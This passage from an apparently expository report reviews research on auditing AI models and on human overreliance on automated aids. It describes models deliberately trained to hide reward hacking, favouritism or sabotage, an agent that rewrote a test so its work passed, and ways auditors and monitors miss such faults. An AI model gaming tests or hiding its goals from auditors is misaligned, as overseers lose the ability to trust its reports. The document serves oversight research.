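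The auditor was an agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It could always chat with the model under test, and it kept a log of its observations and hypotheses. In 12 of the 13 configurations it had an extra tool. At the end of a run it submitted up to ten candidate behaviours, and another model judged whether any matched the planted one. This made success easier than it would be for a reviewer allowed only one guess. Each configuration ran 16 times on each of the 56 models, or 896 times in all.

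### The same tools with and without scaffolding

Three of the extra tools can bring out behaviour that ordinary questions miss. Prefilling supplies the opening words of the model's reply. User sampling makes the model write the user's message instead of its own. Text completion gives it plain text to continue, outside any conversation. Under user sampling, the model that favours Anthropic's researchers wrote messages from people who said they worked at Anthropic. An obvious next test is to ask for feedback as an Anthropic researcher and then as someone else.

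With the plain version of each tool, the auditor had to think of every input itself. The other version had scaffolding, built-in support that does part of the work of using a tool well. The auditor could give a short hint, and a helper model would write 20 or 100 varied inputs, run them all and return the results together.

| What the auditor had | Share of runs that found the behaviour |
|---|---|
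| Chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat and a plain sampling tool | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Chat and a scaffolded sampling tool | 51.6%, 53.2% and 58.0% |

The plain tools made no real difference, since chance could easily produce a gap of one percentage point. The auditor never called text completion in two thirds of the runs that offered it. Scaffolded text completion reliably exposed some behaviours that the auditor found in only about 15 percent of runs with the plain version. When it had prefilling, it often supplied words the model would probably have said anyway. This is shallow use, like rerunning the rewritten test in the payment case. Sheshadri and colleagues also report that auditors often called a useful tool only five to ten times before going back to ordinary conversation.

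The auditor and the helper that wrote the varied inputs were both Claude Haiku 4.5, so the auditor was capable of writing such inputs but didn't do so unprompted. The auditor resembles the architect L1, who knew the fence command but cut the lines one by one. The comparison is imperfect because the helper was given written advice about which inputs tend to work. A scaffolded call also returned up to 100 results, while a plain call returned one, and the auditor's instructions forbade it to write scripts to automate its calls. Some of the gain from scaffolding may therefore come from better advice or from more results.

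The instructions also told the auditor not to use turns on a tool just because it was there, so some of the neglect could be the auditor doing as it was told. Although nobody paid the auditor, its turns were limited, and every call to an unfamiliar tool left fewer for conversation. The results count against explanations that depend on boredom or pay, but not against the explanation that overseers underuse tools because they weigh a tool's likely benefit against the time or effort it takes.

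### Good evidence that doesn't help

Tools that produce good evidence when tested alone often fail to make an auditor more successful, a problem Sheshadri and colleagues call a "tool-to-agent gap". They tested each tool alone by running it on the models without the auditor and having another model judge whether its output pointed to the planted behaviour.

In one of these tests, the judge already knew the behaviour. That makes evidence much easier to recognise, so hindsight may explain part of the gap. In another, harder test, a model that didn't know the behaviour had to guess it from the tool's output.

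The researchers blame noisy output as well as underuse, because it can distract an auditor from a better approach. One configuration gave auditors results from Petri, whose ready-made scenarios mostly concern sabotage and so had little to do with most of the planted behaviours. Auditors that read Petri's summaries questioned the model roughly a third as often as auditors with chat alone. Half of these auditors used their questions to follow up ideas from Petri, such as self-preservation, which auditors with chat alone almost never raised.

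Another tool altered the model's activations to push it towards honesty. This often produced confessions to faults the model didn't have, and auditors pursued the false leads. On one of the four groups of models, auditors with Petri's results did 5 percentage points worse than auditors with chat alone, and those with the honesty tool did 11 points worse.

The auditor could also have the right evidence and fail to turn it into a hypothesis. For the model that cheats on programming tests, a sparse autoencoder showed features about the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. The auditor asked general questions about puzzles and code, but didn't check whether the model's solutions worked beyond the given test cases. Another model grows more enthusiastic as a conversation goes on. Petri's summaries described this directly, but auditors mistook it for sycophancy.

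The AI auditor's failures are harder to divide into stages than those of the people in the coding experiment, because the researchers support their three explanations with examples and with counts for particular tools. It is unclear which of the three contributed most to the auditor's failures.

### Where interpretability tools helped

One model expresses scepticism about AI regulation when a conversation turns to specific laws. In one version of the model, the auditor found this behaviour in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 with a sparse autoencoder. The autoencoder's feature list included items on AI governance and regulation, which led the auditor to ask about AI policy. The auditor found the behaviour in 14 runs with activation oracles, which are models trained to answer questions about another model's activations, and in 15 runs each with scaffolded prefilling and scaffolded text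 completion, which don't involve looking inside the model.

No interpretability tool helped with the model that favours Anthropic's researchers. Scaffolded user sampling exposed this favouritism in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another.

Interpretability tools helped mainly with models that were easy to audit anyway. The easiest group had learned their behaviours from documents describing them and had the weaker training against confession. Averaged over all the tools, the auditor succeeded in 51.3 percent of runs on this group. The hardest group had learned from example conversations and had the stronger training against confession, and the auditor succeeded in only 22.2 percent of runs. On that group, the auditor did worse with 9 of the 12 tools than with chat alone, and no tool raised its success rate by more than 2.1 percentage points, so it would have lost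 little by ignoring the extra tool.

A reviewer doesn't know in advance which group a real model resembles. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) found that changing only the source of the training data could make the same planted behaviour easier or harder to read with interpretability tools.

### Stronger auditors

Claude Haiku 4.5 was well behind the best models of late 2026, and a stronger auditor might choose tools and interpret their results better. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the auditor. The model under test had learned to exploit known errors in the system that scores a model's answers during training, and to conceal this. The paper's new tool translates an activation into a few paragraphs of text. Auditors with it could find the root cause without seeing any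 training data, while sparse autoencoders did not reliably help.

Access to more training data sometimes made the stronger auditor worse. The incriminating documents were in the text used for the first stage of training, and auditors that could search only this text did better than auditors that could search all the training data. The auditors with full access mostly searched the data from later training, apparently because they expected the fault to come from there.

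Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, tried to leave the auditor less to interpret by training a small add-on that makes a model describe behaviours it has learned. With this tool, AuditBench's standard auditor succeeded in 59 percent of runs, compared with 53 percent for the next-best tool. That comparison uses AuditBench's original figures. Its creators later found an error in the training data for some of their models, retrained them and repeated the experiments, which produced the 58.0 percent for the best scaffolded tool. The add-on's lead might therefore be very small on the corrected models.

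Planted behaviours may also flatter interpretability tools. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, looked at mistakes and oddities that models showed without anyone planting them. In one case, the model Gemma 3 had to explain this line of code:

randomNum(max, min) = floor(random × max) + min

For randomNum(10, 2), the random part gives a whole number from 0 to 9, so the result is between 2 and 11. Gemma got the range wrong in 26 of 30 responses, typically stating 2 to 9. When the researchers changed the misleading names "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", Gemma made the mistake once in 30.

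The researchers gave Claude Opus 4.8 the original conversation and asked whether a change like this would alter the behaviour. Opus did no better with a sparse autoencoder, an activation oracle or Fraser-Taliente's tool than with the conversation alone. The result was the same for GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and in a version where Claude Fable 5 spent a night trying to improve the instructions and settings for each tool.

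The tools' output changed Opus's answers, helping in some cases and misleading in others, so neglect doesn't explain this failure. The output usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but almost never included a causal link between them. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that a planted behaviour stands out because it activates concepts that appear nowhere in the prompt, whereas the cause of a natural behaviour is already in the prompt. In their test, the tools could only read activations, not change them, and some of the answers may have been impossible to predict.

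Extra records can also add little to an audit. In *Audit tools of the trade*, Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026) ran Petri with GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.5 as auditors and let them read transcripts of the target model's behaviour on an existing test. Scores for reward hacking rose in all four pairings of auditor and target, in one case from 1.7 to 6.1 on a ten-point scale. But the auditors had also received the abstract of the paper describing that test, and the abstract alone produced most of the increase. The transcripts had no consistent effect on the other two behaviours tested, and each combination had about 20 runs.

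### Similar failures, possibly different causes

The AI auditor's habits look much like those of Fu and Gray's computer users. Ordinary conversation is general and returns a sensible reply at every step, whereas text completion often returns odd fragments that are hard to interpret. But the auditor may have learned these habits by imitating text that people wrote, or from training that rewarded finishing tasks quickly, without having anything like a person's reluctance to interrupt their work.

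Researchers can test such explanations more easily on a model than on people, because they can change one instruction and run the same auditor again from the start. They could require the auditor to call plain text completion 20 times before concluding anything. If it then did as well as with scaffolding, the main problem would have been that it used the tool too little. If it still failed, it either wrote poor inputs or couldn't interpret the results, and giving it the helper's inputs would show which.

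### People and AI auditors on the same models

No published study appears to have given people and AI auditors identical tools and equal time. The nearest comparison uses an earlier version of the model that exploits scoring errors. In Anthropic's *Auditing hidden objectives*, four teams of researchers investigated this model without knowing what was wrong, and three found the hidden objective. Anthropic later gave an AI agent the same task and similar tools. According to VentureBeat's *Anthropic unveils ‘auditing agents’ to test for AI misalignment*, the agent found the root cause in 10 to 13 percent of attempts, or 42 percent when another agent combined findings from many attempts. The 42 percent figure is the fairer comparison because team members also share findings, but four teams are too few to give a reliable human success rate.

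In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) had a person and an AI auditor work together. They trained three models to sabotage work at Anthropic, without training them to hide it, and added two harmless ones. An automated auditor similar to Petri ran about 700 scenarios, scored the transcripts and wrote an overall report on each model. Its reports and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. Samuel Bowman, who plays a similar part in Anthropic's real audits, then read some of the highest-scoring transcripts and classified all five models correctly within two hours.

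The automated auditor nearly always flagged sabotage by the other two models in its summaries of individual transcripts, but lost it when combining thousands of summaries, many of which described other odd behaviour. A reviewer who read only the overall reports would have missed both saboteurs. The harmless models used for comparison behaved worse than Anthropic's released ones. If the saboteurs had been compared with a released model instead, the averages alone would have exposed all three.

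This is rare evidence from someone who does safety reviews, and it supports opening the records. But it comes from one expert, who knew that some of the models might be saboteurs. In *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (2026), 71 people audited AI systems with the help of AI agents and often accepted the agents' assessments and draft reports with little change.

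## Interface changes that have been tested

People may accept an AI's assessment less readily if they have to make their own first. Cognitive forcing applies this idea by making people commit to a judgment, wait, or ask before they see the AI's answer. It is meant to counter satisficing, because someone who starts with a plausible answer has little reason to keep looking.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested cognitive forcing on 199 people online. For each photograph of a meal, participants picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a replacement with less carbohydrate and a similar flavour. A simulated AI listed the ingredients it had recognised and suggested replacements, with figures for carbohydrate and flavour. In a quarter of the questions, it missed the main source of carbohydrate. For example, given a plate of rice, chicken and peppers,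 it might leave out the rice and suggest replacing the peppers.

Each person answered two rounds of questions using different versions of the interface. The plain versions showed the suggestion and explanation immediately. One forcing version asked people to decide alone and then let them revise their answer, another made them wait 30 seconds for the suggestion, and a third showed the suggestion only if they clicked a button. Another version had no AI.

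| | No AI | Plain | Forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picked the right ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Picked the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI's wrong choice of ingredient | n/a | 64% | 48% |

Forcing more than tripled the share of correct picks when the AI was wrong, but people still did much worse on those questions than people who had no AI. It also didn't improve results overall. Rounded averages suggest that when the AI was right, people picked the right ingredient about 67 percent of the time with forcing, compared with 72 percent in the plain versions. That small estimated loss nearly cancelled the gain because the AI was right three times as often as it was wrong.

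Faults are much rarer in most review queues. If the AI were wrong in 1 case in 100 and forcing had the same effects, it would prevent about 0.2 errors per 100 cases and cause about 5. Forcing would then be worthwhile only if a missed fault did at least 26 times as much damage as a mistaken rejection. That may well be true of a broken payment program, but probably not of a clumsy sentence in a report.

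The three forcing versions did about equally well, although the experiment could easily have missed a modest difference. If they are equally good, employers should choose the quickest. A 30-second wait on each of 200 permission requests would take 100 minutes of a person's day, whereas a click takes a second.

### Who benefited from forcing and who disliked it

Buçinca and colleagues also measured need for cognition, or how much a person enjoys effortful thinking. They concluded that cognitive forcing mostly helped people with a high need for cognition, and warned that it could widen the gap between them and everyone else.

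The results only partly support this. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised correct picks from 8 to 29 percent among people with a high need for cognition and from 9 to 26 percent among the rest, which is nearly as large a gain. The difference between the groups was clearer when a correct answer also had to include the best replacement. The first group improved from 2 to 11 percent and the second from 3 to 6 percent, an increase that could have been due to chance.

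High scorers, who gained most from forcing, also liked it least. With forcing, they rated their trust in the AI at 3.56 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.89 without it, and were less keen to use the system often. The others showed no clear preference. Participants as a whole found the forcing versions more complex but no more difficult. If a company let reviewers turn forcing off, the people it helps most might therefore be the first to do so.

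Forcing designs don't always work. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a 373-person experiment in which three such designs failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations about psychiatric patients' risk of violence. The failure was clearest among people with a low need for cognition.

Applying the idea to AI review also requires deciding what to hide. In the payment case, the misleading answer is the agent's closing message that all tests pass. A forcing design could withhold that message until the reviewer had looked at the edits and written down a judgment. But the monitor's warning about reward hacking is correct, and hiding it could make step 41 harder to find. Judging sixty steps independently also takes much longer than judging a plate of food.

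### Questions about an AI's plan

Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested forcing on a task closer to approving an agent's work. They asked 214 people online to review an AI's plan and the resulting draft for five writing tasks, such as analysing product reviews or summarising a news article. Three of the plans contained a planted flaw (a wrong step, a missing step or some irrelevant steps), and the draft always repeated it.

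Before giving a final verdict, participants in one group chose one of the AI's steps and described the assumptions behind it. Another group picked the most critical step and considered what would happen if it failed or changed. A third group did both tasks, and a comparison group just clicked "Proceed".

People accepted flawed work least often after the question about assumptions and most often after the what-if question, and this was the only clear difference in acceptance. Neither question clearly reduced acceptance compared with the "Proceed" button, so the result is stronger evidence that the choice of question matters than that asking one helps. Neither question noticeably increased participants' mental load.

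A further analysis, which adjusted for differences between people and tasks, gives the opposite ranking. People who answered the assumptions question had less than half the "Proceed" group's odds of judging correctly. This analysis also reverses the order of task difficulty, making flawed plans look easier to judge than sound ones, so Ghosh and colleagues may have swapped the codes for right and wrong answers. The assumptions question helped considerably if they did, but the question did harm if the analysis is correct.

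The assumptions question was also more specific than the what-if question. GPT-4o wrote possible assumptions for each step of each plan, while the what-if question used the same template every time. The assumptions question may therefore have worked better because it pointed people to particular details, rather than because thinking about assumptions is better than imagining alternatives.

Everyone had to answer the question they were given, so a usage log would show perfect compliance in both groups. Participants thought the what-if question was more helpful, although the group that answered it accepted more flawed work than any other. A company that chose between the questions based on completion rates or staff opinion would have had no reason to pick the better one.

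### Making a check easier than the task

Another approach is to reduce the effort a good check takes, rather than force people to spend more effort on a decision. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argued that explanations often fail because using them takes about as much work as doing the task alone.

One experiment used mazes with four possible exits. An AI suggested an exit and was right 80 percent of the time. Some participants also saw a highlighted line showing the AI's route, which went through a wall when the AI was wrong. In a large maze, checking whether the line crosses a wall is much quicker than searching for the way out. The line saves little time in a small maze, because people can solve the maze almost as fast as they can check the line.

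The results from 340 people mostly fitted this account. In the largest mazes, 50 squares by 50, people with the line accepted fewer wrong suggestions and chose the right exit more often. The line made no detectable difference in mazes of 10 by 10, as the researchers had expected, or in mazes of 25 by 25, where they had expected it to help.

Another 170 people got the route as written directions, such as left, left, up, right. They accepted more wrong suggestions than people who saw the highlighted line, and about as many as people who got no explanation. The route was the same, but readers of the directions had to trace it through the maze one word at a time. In the payment case, a side-by-side comparison of the test before and after the edit would resemble the highlighted line, while a long written account of all sixty steps would be more like the directions.

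Vasconcelos and colleagues also tried making the mistake obvious by turning the line blue where it crossed a wall. None of the 15 people who saw this version accepted a wrong suggestion. But the group was very small, and software that can detect an illegal move could reject the route without asking anyone. A console could similarly highlight or block every edit to a test file, but reviewers would still have to find the faults that nobody has written a rule for.

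The line also always accurately showed the route behind the AI's answer, whereas a feature label on an interpretability dashboard can be wrong. Making a wrong label easier to read could just make it more convincing.

In another experiment, the researchers raised the bonus for a correct answer from 1 cent to 50 cents, and people accepted fewer wrong suggestions. This supports the idea that people weigh the effort of checking against what they gain from it.

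### Withholding part of the explanation

In *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making*, De Jong, Paananen and colleagues (2025) combined forcing with explanations by showing people only part of an explanation, leaving them to work out the rest. In one experiment, 264 people looked for the shortest path through a network, and in another, 210 people corrected spelling and grammar.

People accepted the fewest wrong suggestions with a full explanation, more with a partial one, and the most with none. For these tasks, showing people everything worked better than making them fill in the gaps. This is compatible with the meal experiment, because Buçinca and colleagues delayed a full explanation, whereas de Jong and colleagues removed part of one. The clue in the meal experiment was also an ingredient missing from a list, which is probably easier to overlook than a flaw in a path drawn on the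 screen.

De Jong (2026) adds in a later workshop paper, *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement*, that participants engaged with the partial explanations when they felt able to reason out the answer, and otherwise relied on the AI. Forcing may therefore have the least effect on the hardest cases. In the mazes, by contrast, an easy check helped only on the hardest cases.

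Explanations of language models' answers are also more useful when they expose mistakes. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) found that explanations made people rely more on a model's answers, right or wrong. People relied less on wrong answers when the model gave sources or when its explanation contained inconsistencies. Explanations without such clues seem to have mainly persuaded people to accept the answer. A monitor's summary that cites specific actions, such as the edit at step 41, is therefore better than a smooth paragraph about the session, although a citation helps only if the reviewer can quickly see what it refers to.

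### Following an agent step by step

The interactive dashboards that Kaur and colleagues tested did not make data scientists more accurate. But those dashboards described a finished model, and people may do better if they can follow an agent's work as it happens. To let people do this, Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets*, built PISTA, a Microsoft Excel agent that pauses whenever it changes data or formulas, or makes a decision that affects later steps.

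At each pause, PISTA shows the formula, the cells involved, and an explanation of what it did and why. The user can ask a question or correct just that step. If the correction affects later steps, PISTA creates a branch, which is a new version of the work from that point on, and keeps the old version for comparison. It also suggests questions and edits, much as scaffolding supplied inputs for the AI auditors.

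Sixteen people, mostly graduate students, each did one spreadsheet task with PISTA and another with an ordinary version of the same agent, which made all its changes at once and then summarised them. The tasks included filling in a price column with a lookup formula and removing duplicates.

| | PISTA | Ordinary agent |
|---|---|---|
| Issues found per session | 2.12 | 1.75 |
| Requirements met | 53% | 50% |
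| Average length of a prompt | 13 words | 28 words |

Across all 16 people, the difference is about six more issues found with PISTA. Sabouri and colleagues report no statistical test for it, and their count includes issues that PISTA itself flagged. They also didn't plant the same faults in both versions, so people may have found more issues with PISTA because there were more to find. Finding more issues did not lead to clearly better spreadsheets.

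Participants did seem to understand more of what had happened after using PISTA. When asked to explain what the agent had done and why, they made an average of 4.4 relevant points, compared with 2.9 after using the ordinary agent. But PISTA had explained its steps to them throughout, so some may have been repeating what they had read. The researchers do not report whether pausing at each step slowed the work.

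People used PISTA's features very unevenly.

| Feature | People who used it |
|---|---|
| Branching | 15 of 16 (94%) |
| Explanations of each step | 10 of 16 (62%) |
| Editable list of requirements before starting | 9 of 16 (56%) |
| Formulas and the cells they use | 6 of 16 (38%) |

Branching was the most popular feature, partly because some edits create a branch automatically. Few people used the formula feature, although formulas often provide the most direct evidence of whether a calculation is right. Branching is a poor measure of careful checking, because a reviewer can explore three versions of a spreadsheet without checking the formula they all share.

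Greater visibility also made some people less careful. One participant trusted PISTA more and so "didn't feel the need to be as thorough". That could be a sensible response to good evidence or the start of complacency. Planting the same faults in both versions would help distinguish the two, because complacent users would miss more of them.

Sabouri and colleagues conclude that people should take part in an agent's decisions as it makes them, instead of reviewing the result. Participants reported a stronger sense of control with PISTA, which supports the approach for that purpose, but the study is weak evidence that taking part helps people catch more faults. The approach would also be hard to use when a reviewer receives hundreds of finished transcripts from agents that worked overnight.

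### Showing people a faster method

Better explanations won't help reviewers who settled on a few functions long ago and never open the rest. *Supporting Novice to Expert Transitions in User Interfaces* (Cockburn and colleagues, 2014) and *Dips and Ceilings* (Scarr, Cockburn and colleagues, 2011) review research showing that software users in general seldom switch to faster methods.

In *Skillometers*, Malacria, Scarr and colleagues (2013) designed a small display to encourage people to switch from menus to keyboard shortcuts. When someone mostly picks commands from menus, the display shows that shortcuts would save time and which keys to press. This makes a small benefit easier to notice. In a hypothetical example, if a shortcut saved 2 seconds and a person gave 200 commands a day, they would hardly notice each saving, but the total would be nearly 7 minutes a day.

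In the controlled experiment in *Skillometers*, people with the display learned keyboard shortcuts earlier and faster. This suggests that people don't have to plateau if the software shows them a better method while they work. The display both names the shortcut and shows its benefit, so it is unclear from this result whether people had lacked the knowledge or the motivation.

The same display should work for the filters and searches in a monitoring console, which save a reviewer time. To show the benefit of a thorough check, the display would need a count of the faults the reviewer had missed, which is available only if someone has put known faults in the queue.

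Displaying how many records a reviewer had opened would be simpler, but it could make things worse. Reviewers who wanted a good score could open each record and close it again, which would increase their tool use without improving their detection rate.

### Approval prompts, queues and default views

Several of these researchers also propose changes they did not test. Some would suit the consoles and permission requests that AI reviewers deal with, but these need their own trials.

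PISTA's rule for when to pause could reduce the number of approvals. In an early trial with eight people, Sabouri and colleagues found that very small steps interrupted the work, while large ones were hard to check. So they had PISTA group minor operations and pause only at changes and decisions that mattered. The payment agent would probably have paused at step 41 under this rule, because rewriting a test changes what every later test result means. But they compared PISTA only with an agent that never paused, so they can't show that their rule is better than asking about every action.

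They also propose that interfaces show the operation behind a change before listing everything it affected. If one formula fills 500 cells, the user should see the formula before the 500 highlighted cells. For the payment session, the console's default view, which now shows only "edit file", could show how the test's condition changed. The maze experiments give some reason to expect this to work, since people caught more mistakes when the display made them easy to see. However, the formula view was the least used of the four features, so putting the evidence on screen may not be enough.

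Buçinca and colleagues suggest using forcing only where it is likely to improve the decision. A 30-second wait on each of 10,000 transcripts would take 83 hours. Applying it only to the 585 that the monitor flagged in the earlier example would take about 5 hours. But reviewers would soon learn that only flagged transcripts had a wait, so the wait would reveal the flag it was supposed to hide. Adding the wait to 585 unflagged transcripts would reduce this problem and bring the total to just under 10 hours.

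Researchers could test better approval prompts by adapting Anthropic's test, which swapped a dangerous command into a coding session. Half of the testers would see the usual request, and the other half would first have to choose, from a few specific answers, what the command would change. If the new prompt raised refusals of the dangerous command from 14 to 25 percent, about 200 testers in each group would give the researchers an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. They would also have to count refusals of harmless commands, because a prompt that only made people nervous would increase those too.

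### After the first session

The meal experiment took participants about 15 minutes, and the trials of PISTA and of questions about AI plans took about an hour. De Jong writes that researchers have mostly tested cognitive forcing and similar methods in single sessions like these, which can't show whether the effects last.

Some of these effects probably won't last. De Jong warns that people may learn to answer a repeated question without thinking, as they learn to dismiss repeated security warnings. Surprise also fades, and in the coding experiment, wariness after a visible failure may have disappeared after a single success. Highlighting a line through a maze makes checking easier without depending on surprise, so easier checks may keep their effect longer than forced questions. But they could also encourage complacency if the line almost never crossed a wall.

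Workplace pressure can also lead employers to abandon a good design. Making staff answer questions takes time, and de Jong points out that many employers adopt AI to make decisions faster. A manager who sees fewer closed cases, but not the faults that staff caught, has a reason to switch the questions off. Companies that sell oversight tools face similar pressure if a competitor's product doesn't interrupt users.

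De Jong also worries that people could come to rely on the questions. A reviewer who thinks about an agent's assumptions only when prompted may stop when the company changes its software. Researchers could test this by giving reviewers the questions for three months, with known faults in their queues, and then removing the questions for half of the reviewers. If that half immediately caught fewer faults, they had depended on the questions. If they kept catching as many as the others, and more than reviewers who had never had the questions, they had probably learned to ask them unprompted.

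## Training and feedback that have been tested

Employers can also train people to use a tool better without changing it. Production bias is an obstacle here too, because people who want to get on with their work tend to skip the training. John Carroll, who described the bias with Rosson, designed two remedies for this problem. *Minimalist Design for Active Users* presents both as help for beginners who would rather solve their own problems than do drills.

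### A manual for people who skip the manual

The first remedy was a short manual for the Displaywriter, an IBM word processor. Carroll and other IBM researchers had watched learners ignore whole sections of the standard manual, which one learner called "just information," and try to do something useful instead.

Learners using the new "minimal manual" created their first document, a letter, after seven pages, while those using the commercial manual had to wait until page 70. The minimal manual ran to 45 pages, less than a quarter of the commercial manual's length, and left out some details so that learners had to look at the screen. It also included questions such as "Can you find this prompt on the screen?" A learner who couldn't find the prompt had probably made a mistake, and the manual included instructions for recovering from common mistakes.

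Carroll, Smith-Kerker and colleagues (1987), in *The Minimal Manual*, compared the two manuals in two trials with office workers.

| | First trial | Second trial |
|---|---|---|
| People | 19 | 32 |
| Setting | Simulated office, up to three days | One day with an observer |
| Learning time with the minimal manual | 40% less | Fixed by the researchers |
| Parts of tasks completed with the minimal manual | 2.7 times as many | 58% more |

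The figure of 2.7 is partly due to time limits, because people with the commercial manual ran out of time before the later tasks. On the three basic tasks alone, people with the minimal manual completed 50 percent more.

People in the second trial spent an average of 145 minutes, almost half their time, recovering from errors. Those with the minimal manual made fewer of the three common errors it addressed. They also made 20 percent fewer errors overall and spent 10 percent less time recovering, but both differences could have been due to chance. *Designing Minimal Computer Manuals from Scratch* describes a similar result for an e-mail program. Among thirty beginners, those with a minimal manual, about 13 percent as long as the commercial one, learned 30 percent faster.

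The second remedy was a "training wheels" version of the word processor, which blocked functions that beginners rarely need but often trigger by mistake. In *Blocking Learner Error States in a Training-Wheels System*, Carroll and Carrithers found that it made learning more efficient in two experiments, one with people who learned by doing and one with people who learned from the book.

Both remedies reduce the effort a tool takes in its first hours of use, which matters to a reviewer with a full queue. A minimal manual for a monitoring console could start with the payment case, as an exercise in which the reviewer finds out whether the agent changed a test. Reviewers might read in its note on recovering from errors that if the test also passes on the unrepaired program, they are running the rewritten test.

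But the trials measured how fast beginners got going, not whether experienced users later took up better methods. Most users of the minimal manual tried the open-ended exercises for the first four topics, but very few tried any after that. Training wheels could make a plateau worse in an oversight tool if they blocked the functions that expose silent defects. A reviewer who had worked happily for a month without a button for comparing two versions of a file might not notice when it appeared.

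### Letting people see the tool fail

Reviewers who know a tool may still check too little because they trust it. Dietrich Manzey's group at the Berlin Institute of Technology studied this with a simulated spacecraft life-support system. The system keeps oxygen, pressure and temperature within limits until a part such as a valve or sensor breaks. An automated aid then sounds an alarm, names the fault and recommends a repair.

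Operators can verify the diagnosis against raw data, such as tank levels and flow rates. Each reading stays hidden until the operator clicks on it, and disappears after ten seconds. The researchers knew which readings were needed to check each diagnosis, so they measured complacency as the share of those readings that an operator left unopened. Someone who opens three of the four readings needed to confirm a leaking valve has left a quarter unchecked. This share measures underuse better than a count of clicks does, because it includes only the evidence that bears on the decision.

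Bahner, Hüper and Manzey used this method in 2008 to test a form of training on 24 people. Some were only told that the aid could fail, while others also saw it give wrong diagnoses during training. The second group later checked more of the necessary data, but not all of it. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) reports that 21 percent of participants in the 2008 experiment accepted a wrong diagnosis when the aid later gave one. That is about five people, too few to show whether the training prevented this mistake. The people who made it had generally checked less data than the others.

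The training had a narrow effect. In the group's early work, people who had seen the aid give wrong diagnoses checked later diagnoses more thoroughly, but did not look at the system more often while the aid was silent. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey then tested training with missed faults. They told 24 engineering students that the aid could fail, and for half of them it missed two of the ten faults in training. The students then worked with the aid for 100 minutes, during which it missed two faults and finally gave a wrong diagnosis.

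| | Only told about failures | Also met missed faults in training |
|---|---|---|
| Readings opened per minute while the aid was silent | 14.4 | 19.1 |
| Overlooked the first fault the aid missed | 80% | 18% |
| Overlooked the second fault the aid missed | 22% | 18% |

Students who had seen the alarm miss faults watched the system more closely, but were no better at verifying diagnoses. On average, students opened about 60 percent of the relevant readings, with no clear difference between the groups, and 74 percent accepted the wrong diagnosis at the end. Those who had seen the misses seem to have learned that the alarm was unreliable but still trusted the aid's diagnoses.

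A company that shows its reviewers a few missed flags should therefore not expect them to become more sceptical of the monitor's summaries or of feature labels. Bahner and colleagues recommend that training include failures of every function people rely on. Training for a console would then include at least a fault with no flag, a flag with a wrong explanation, and a summary that leaves out the important step.

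The students who had only heard about failures did almost as well as the others by the second missed fault, so people may learn as much from a single failure on the job as from one in training. But an unrepaired fault in the simulation eventually pushes the cabin's conditions visibly out of range, whereas a reviewer who approves a defect with no visible effects usually won't learn of the mistake unless somebody arranges it.

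### How long the lesson lasts

Manzey and colleagues studied a larger group of 88 engineering students. For half of them, the aid's first diagnosis of the session was wrong. The aid then gave either 5 or 20 correct diagnoses before a wrong one at the end. Only 2 of the 44 students (4.5 percent) who had seen the early failure accepted the last diagnosis, compared with 9 of the 44 (about 20 percent) who had not.

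In the longer sessions, students who had seen the early failure opened an average of 97.4 percent of the necessary readings, compared with 92.0 percent for the others. Their trust in the aid recovered gradually over about 20 correct diagnoses, but they kept checking. This suggests that a habit of checking can outlast the suspicion that started it, although the longer sessions lasted only about two hours. Among students who had seen the early failure, none of the 22 who then got 5 correct diagnoses accepted the wrong diagnosis, while 2 of the 22 who got 20 did. The difference could be chance or the start of a decline.

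These results conflict less than they seem to with an earlier review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, by Parasuraman and Manzey (2010). The review concludes that simple practice does not overcome complacency and that training or instructions cannot prevent automation bias. The 2012 experiment reduced the bias but did not eliminate it. It also did not rely on simple practice, and practice with an aid that always works gives people no reason to check it.

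### Opening the evidence and not taking it in

Eleven students in the 2012 experiment accepted the wrong diagnosis. Six had left some of the necessary readings unopened, but the other five had opened them all, and the data contradicted the aid. The researchers stopped the simulation right after the decision and asked the students what they had seen. Four of the five couldn't report it correctly. Three of those four remembered a normal nitrogen flow, as the wrong diagnosis implied, when the flow had been much lower.

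In another experiment in the same paper, 18 students accepted a wrong diagnosis, although 11 of them had opened all the necessary readings. Manzey and colleagues call this failure "looking-but-not-seeing". Even a log showing that someone opened every necessary reading can therefore overstate how well they checked. Students who noticed the error had spent longer on the readings that contradicted the aid.

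Training that rewards people for opening records could therefore produce reviewers who open them and learn nothing. The researchers' questionnaire suggests a better exercise, in which a trainer stops a reviewer after a decision and asks what the original test returned, or which line of code the agent changed at step 41. Of the 77 students who rejected the wrong diagnosis, only 4 couldn't recall all the readings they had checked, so the question separates people who took in the evidence from those who only displayed it.

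### False threats in airport X-rays

Airports use threat image projection to show baggage screeners their misses during ordinary work. Screeners search X-ray images of luggage for guns, knives and bombs, which are very rare. The system inserts an artificial threat into some of the images. Hofer and Schwaninger explain in *Using threat image projection data for assessing individual screener performance* that a screener who doesn't respond in time gets a message saying they missed a projected image. Screeners also get a message when they find one, or when they raise an alarm and nothing was projected.

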